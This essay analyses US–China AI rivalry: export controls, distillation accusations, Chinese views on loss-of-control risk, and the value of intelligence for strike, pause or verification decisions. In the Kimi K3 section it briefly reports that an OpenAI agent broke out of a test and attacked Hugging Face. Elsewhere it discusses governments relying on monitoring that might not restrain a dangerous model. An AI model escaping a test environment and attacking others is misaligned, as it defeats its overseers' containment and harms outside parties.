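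The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. DeepSeek's founder has said for years that AGI is the goal. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes a paper in which 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI. In April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. The public record shows that Chinese companies want AGI and that the government lets them pursue it. It does not show a state crash programme, although a secret one would leave little public trace.

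Learning whether Beijing is racing to AGI would not settle whether it fears catastrophe, and the same fact can be reassuring on one question and worrying on the other. Xi's support for open-weight models suggests that he is more interested in spreading Chinese AI than in winning a secret race to AGI, but also that he isn't very afraid of what strangers might do with the models. A government that thinks AGI is far off might ignore the danger and be unprepared when one of its companies builds it.

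How much Chinese officials worry about catastrophic risk may also depend on how capable they expect AI to become. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to match people but never greatly surpass them has less reason to fear losing control of it. If officials share this view, a Chinese negotiator could be sincerely concerned about "risk" but mean something much milder than an American counterpart does.

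### Whether "Beijing" has one view

Beijing may have no settled view on catastrophic risk. SCSP divides the Chinese bureaucracy roughly into two camps. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC want control, while the planning commission and the industry ministry want rapid adoption. A smaller group around the science ministry, Shanghai AI Laboratory and some universities worries about frontier risks, but has much less power. Public military doctrine shows little sign that anyone in the armed forces wants restraint. The camps overlap, since the CAC also supervises TC260, which published the framework's warnings about loss of control.

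All of these bodies answer to the same Party leadership, so Xi could settle their differences, but it is less clear that he has. The study session, the framework and the Shanghai speech all call for both development and safety, so every ministry can cite them for what it already wanted to do. None of them sets out which takes priority if a laboratory finds that its best model is dangerous. If Xi hasn't decided that, the question is a mystery in Nye's sense.

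Other questions are easier for an intelligence agency to answer, such as which office has the authority to stop a release, what briefings its head has read, and whether anyone has ever used that authority. Bick and Potter similarly urge the agencies to map the networks of officials, companies and experts around foreign governments. For AI, this would probably teach Washington more than another attempt to work out what Xi believes.

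### How a sincere belief could fail to bind

Sincere fear of advanced AI may change behavior very little. Executives at American AI companies warn that the technology could escape human control, but they keep building it because they expect someone else to do so if they stop. Chinese leaders could reason the same way, as the model of Abraham and colleagues predicts. After the September summit, Trump said he still meant to outpace China, which gave Beijing no reason to expect American restraint.

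Chinese leaders may also believe in the danger but think they can manage it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. An official who holds that view can promise to monitor a model closely and see no need to stop it. The official's belief in the danger would be sincere, but the restraint would depend on monitoring that might not work.

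Beijing's orders can also weaken as they pass down to local officials and companies. Local officials want to show that they have built data centres and met adoption targets. China has nearly 1,000 large language models (Thorbecke 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*), so a regulator checking them for dangerous abilities would have to choose which ones to examine. A company short of money or chips would be tempted to report falsely that its model had passed.

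Competition can also gradually weaken a sincere belief in catastrophic risk. Each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, but a Chinese company that held one back would lose its customers within weeks. Setting rules in advance for which test result must stop a release makes this gradual weakening less likely. Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines are meant to serve this purpose, but no ministry has made them binding on Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

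## What US policy has responded to so far

The record of US decisions should show whether knowledge of China's capabilities or of its intentions moves US strategy more. In the six cases below, officials never publicly cited a judgement about Beijing's sincerity on catastrophic risk as their reason for acting. News about Chinese capabilities mattered more often, but it explains less about US decisions than headlines at the time suggested.

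| Case | What was new | What changed | How soon | Chinese sincerity in the stated reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Fast progress in American AI | Limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making machines to China | 19 months after a federal commission's warning | No; officials cited military use and repression |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | A Chinese model close to the best US ones | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | 3 months | No |
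| Renewed sales of the H20 (July 2025) and H200 (January 2026) | Little about Chinese AI | Nvidia could again seek licences to sell to China | 3 months after the H20 restriction | No |
| Distillation, 2026 | US companies' records of mass copying | White House memo, a bill in a House committee, a warning from three agencies | 3 to 7 months | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | A Chinese model that seemed only weeks behind | White House accusations; limits on rented chips | 6 days; 4 months | No |
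| AI talks, 2026 | An American model that could build cyberattacks | A dialogue and an incident channel | 1 month to reach a summit agenda, 5 to agree | No; officials cited shared risks |

### Controls without a Chinese breakthrough

The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. No Chinese model had surprised Washington, and some experts put the US lead at three years or more, according to Chow.

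Progress in American AI seems to have mattered more. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and in 2021 a federal commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the 2022 controls partly to a belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Officials changed their goal because they had come to think AI might become more powerful than they had expected. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

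The Commerce Department did make claims about Chinese intentions, saying that China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces and abuse human rights. Evidence that Chinese leaders feared losing control of AI would not have rebutted either charge, because a government can have that fear and still want to use advanced computing for both purposes.

### DeepSeek R1 and Nvidia's chips

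DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, so R1 only gave him another argument for doing so. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke it. Supporters of chip controls used the same model to argue for stricter controls.

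In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. According to Nvidia, the government was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This is the best example of news about Chinese AI capabilities leading to a tighter rule, although officials didn't name DeepSeek's R1 model as the reason.

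The administration reversed itself in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the chips were part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Chinese AI was no less worrying than before. Alibaba released its Qwen3 Thinking model in July, only about four months behind the US frontier.

The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure used in the export rules. Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China, and the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, did so in January. The bureau's stated purpose in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) was to maintain American technological superiority, which had also been the reason for keeping such chips from China. Exporters had to show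 that US customers would not have to wait, and could send China no more than half as many chips as they sold in the United States. If American customers bought a million H200s, China could buy up to 500,000, more than three times the middle estimate of what smugglers brought in during 2024.

Sacks defended chip sales by arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. This argument depends on whether access to American chips slows China's chip industry. Early evidence suggests it may not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

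In two other cases, the administration held back to protect its relations with Beijing:

- **DeepSeek and the Entity List.** US suppliers need a licence, which is hard to get, to sell to any company on this list. In 2025 a committee of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The administration had still not listed them by June 2026 because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.
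- **Affiliates of listed companies.** In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its controls to affiliates of companies that were already on its lists. It suspended the change after six weeks, for a year, while China agreed to license exports of rare earths and several other minerals, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

The agencies had already judged DeepSeek a security risk. More intelligence on its models would probably not have changed the outcome, because concern about angering Beijing held up the listing.

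### Distillation, Kimi K3 and rented chips

The evidence of distillation came mainly from American companies. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and OpenAI described similar activity in a memo to Congress. By mid-May the White House had issued its own memo and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill. The NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory in September.

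The basic accusation was already old when officials responded. Sacks and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, and in April a House committee concluded that it was highly likely. Officials acted once the companies had shown how much the copying had grown and had asked for help. The companies had a commercial interest in the result, though this doesn't make their figures wrong.

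Mahmood (2026) told Congress in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that Chinese models stay a few months behind so consistently that independent innovation was unlikely to explain it. This is weak evidence, because Epoch AI's estimates of the lag since 2023 range from four to 14 months. Mahmood also acknowledged that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI, which is what an official would most need to know.

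Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. By 20 July some officials had revived an effort to effectively ban Chinese open models, according to an Axios report cited in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026). On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

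Washington was alarmed because the US lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. The British and American testing institutes then found that K3 was far behind the best US models at hacking. A ban based on the first impression would also have hurt defenders. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) points out that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used a Chinese open model in its response when an OpenAI agent broke out of a test that month and attacked the site. No general ban followed, and in November the House Homeland Security Committee still found Chinese models in wide use across the American economy.

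On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule themselves, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A scandal at Nvidia seems to explain the timing better than K3 does, although the rule also seems to fit Kratsios's accusation. Congress had known about the loophole for much longer, and a bill to close it passed the House in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, then stalled in the Senate. In November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of passing chips to China.

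A week later the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any diversion had occurred. The government had earlier left DeepSeek off the list despite its own agencies' findings about that company.

Washington could also learn more about Chinese computing power from the new rule. Data centres that serve Chinese companies have to identify their users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that they need a licence above 12 million units of processing performance. That equals about 760 chips of the H100 generation, which would have needed about six months to train Qwen3 Thinking.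 Rented chips have been among the hardest parts of Chinese compute to count, and data centre owners who comply will now create a record of them.

### Why Washington agreed to talk

The capabilities of an American model, Anthropic's Mythos, put AI safety on the agenda for the May summit in Beijing. Shortly before the summit, Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation but the United States set the global standard. He then led the US side in the talks.

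In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China. Neither he nor Trump said that Beijing had shown it was sincere. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

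An incident channel requires little trust. If Beijing reports an accident honestly, the United States gains a warning, and if Beijing stays silent, the United States has lost little by staffing the line. Knowing whether Beijing was sincere therefore hardly mattered for this decision, though it would matter much more if Washington were considering a pause that it couldn't verify.

### Does capability news drive policy?

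If US policy followed news about Chinese AI, officials would usually tighten it after alarming news and loosen it after reassuring news. The H20 restriction, which came after R1's release, fits this pattern. The return of H20 sales during a month of strong Chinese releases does not, and neither does the decision to leave DeepSeek off the Entity List. Officials also knew about distillation and rented chips long before they acted.

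People also responded to the same news with opposite policies, depending on what they already believed about AI. Biden's advisers increasingly thought AGI might arrive soon, so they wanted to keep chips from China. Several of Trump's advisers doubted this and wanted the rest of the world to depend on American technology. Both groups said they were trying to beat China, but they disagreed about how AI would develop, which no source in Beijing could have settled.

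Lobbying affected what officials believed and did. Nvidia argued that export controls were misguided, while Anthropic called for stricter ones. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer recounts, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer is defending its own thesis, that the industry has oversold the race, and its main funder is a foundation that, according to the article, influenced Biden's policy. But its account still gives agencies good reason to check what companies tell them about China.

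Other officials have a fixed view of the Communist Party that news of either kind would hardly change. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The Homeland Security Committee presents this as a reason to act early on AI. It is also an example of a warning that changed little for years because acting on it was expensive.

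These decisions don't appear to respond to evidence of China's sincerity, but that is weaker evidence than it seems that policymakers ignore sincerity. A Chinese model has a release date, test scores and often an effect on share prices, so outsiders can easily see what Washington did next. Evidence of sincerity is more likely to appear in a secret report or a routine official document, which outsiders can't match to a decision. Several of these cases are also well known because a Chinese model made headlines, so the list was likely to favour capability news.

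The official reasons for export rules are also unlikely to include a view on whether Xi fears runaway AI, because the law behind the rules concerns national security and foreign policy. Officials may have ignored evidence of sincerity because it was poor. In the worked example, a source on sincerity that is right less than about 56% of the time has no value. The record shows that US officials have made policy without good evidence on this question, but it doesn't show that such evidence would have no effect.

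### When to stop China by force

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds that frontier models reach. It also recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, has said that US agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres.

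Intervention would depend above all on an estimate of how close China was to AGI. In Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programmes, the same kind of estimate triggers the attack. Stokes would have much less reason to consider intervention if AGI arrived gradually, with no single threshold to watch for, or if the first country to build it gained no lasting advantage. CNAS takes both possibilities seriously. It also finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's priorities but isn't the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley.

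RAND, another think tank, ran exercises in which participants advised the US government after the development of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the advice depended on how much time participants thought was left, and that this depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Two presidents could therefore read the same intelligence and reach opposite decisions. Bypassing procedures would also exclude some of the people most likely to notice a mistake.

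Mistakes are likely if agencies watch for a rare event over many years. Suppose that they review the evidence every three months for five years, and that each review has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that China is on the verge of AGI. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If China really is on the verge in 1% of quarters, and the agencies would notice 90% of the time, an alarm would be right only about 31% of the time:

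(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.31

These figures are illustrative, but even fairly accurate monitoring would produce more false alarms than true ones if the event is this rare.

A strike based on a false alarm could start a war between two nuclear powers over a training run that would have failed anyway. CNAS also suggests preparing to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. A mistake in that case would waste some effort and perhaps cause a diplomatic row. A strike therefore requires far more confidence than espionage does. The case for a strike would also depend on Beijing's aims, which analysts cannot learn by counting chips.

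### A lead built on compute

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped China from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. The argument relies on a large difference in computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4% of the total processing performance of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and accuses them of copying its models, so it would gain from the policies it recommends.

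The claim about compute can be tested. If the new limits on rented chips work and distillation becomes much harder, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year or two. If they were still only about six months behind even then, Anthropic would have good reason to change its mind. The best Chinese models of 2025 already performed far better than their training compute would suggest, though Anthropic attributes much of this to distillation and chips obtained through loopholes.

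The other part of the case, about the regime, is harder to test. Anthropic says that the Communist Party uses AI to censor, repress minorities and hack foreign governments, and that better AI would let it do more. Good evidence that Xi fears losing control of AI would not answer this concern, because some of the worst uses in Anthropic's account require a model that does exactly what the Party wants. Probably only a change in how China is governed, or in how it uses AI against people, would change Anthropic's mind.

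Sincerity matters more to Anthropic's claim that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the US lead is large. This is plausible if Beijing negotiates because it is weak. But in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country that is behind must fear catastrophe more than twice as much before it will join a pause as it would have to if the two countries were level. Stafford and colleagues also find that a hostile country that is behind but has fairly good technology may deploy it before understanding the risks. Knowing how Chinese leaders would react to falling two years behind would therefore be more useful to Anthropic than a more exact figure for today's gap.

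If Anthropic is wrong about what the controls can achieve, American chip companies lose sales and China has another reason to build its own industry. Washington could reverse the controls, as it did with the H20 after three months, but Chinese customers might not come back. The more serious loss would be an agreement that Beijing would have accepted while the two countries were closer.

### Agreements built on fear or on inspection

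Some advocates of an agreement think that a shared fear of catastrophe could be enough to stop a race. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, both countries have reason to keep accelerating until they have a way to coordinate that rests on common knowledge of the risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and argue that racing isn't in any country's interest, including the likely winner's. They summarise the opposing view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the US payoffs are:

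| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3 | 0 |
| US races | 4 | 2 |

If these numbers are right, the United States should race whatever China does, so knowing China's plans has no value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, even for a country that races alone. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, but if this danger cut the 4 to 2, the United States should hold back when it thinks the chance that China will do so too is above two thirds. If it put that chance at 60%, it would race and get a payoff of 2, while perfect knowledge of China's plans would raise its average payoff to 2.6. Whether intelligence on China's plans has any value here therefore depends on how dangerous one thinks AGI is.

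Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be warranted if the other side were certain to race, so proof of a secret Chinese crash programme that would continue whatever Washington did should change their minds. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that the United States can influence what China does.

If Washington wrongly concluded that Beijing was insincere, it would pass up a worthwhile offer, which loses 35 points in decision B. Trusting an insincere government loses 30, so on those numbers neither mistake is clearly safer. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of false reassurance. But a false report of a secret programme could do more than 35 points of damage, because the US might respond with a crash effort, and that might persuade Beijing to start a real programme.

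Advocates of verification need to know much less about what Chinese leaders believe. Their case depends on inspectors being able to find hidden chips and tell a forbidden training run from ordinary use. It would fail if a test showed that a developer could hide a dangerous run from inspectors, or if someone found a way to train a dangerous model with very little computing power. American engineers could investigate both possibilities in their own data centres. A better estimate of China's hidden chips would also help.

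Inspectors would raise false alarms too. In August 1997 US officials suspected that Russia had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but seismologists traced the signal to an undersea earthquake. Similarly, a data centre busy serving customers might look as if it were training a banned model. An agreement could limit the damage by letting the accused country explain itself and admit inspectors before the other side responded.
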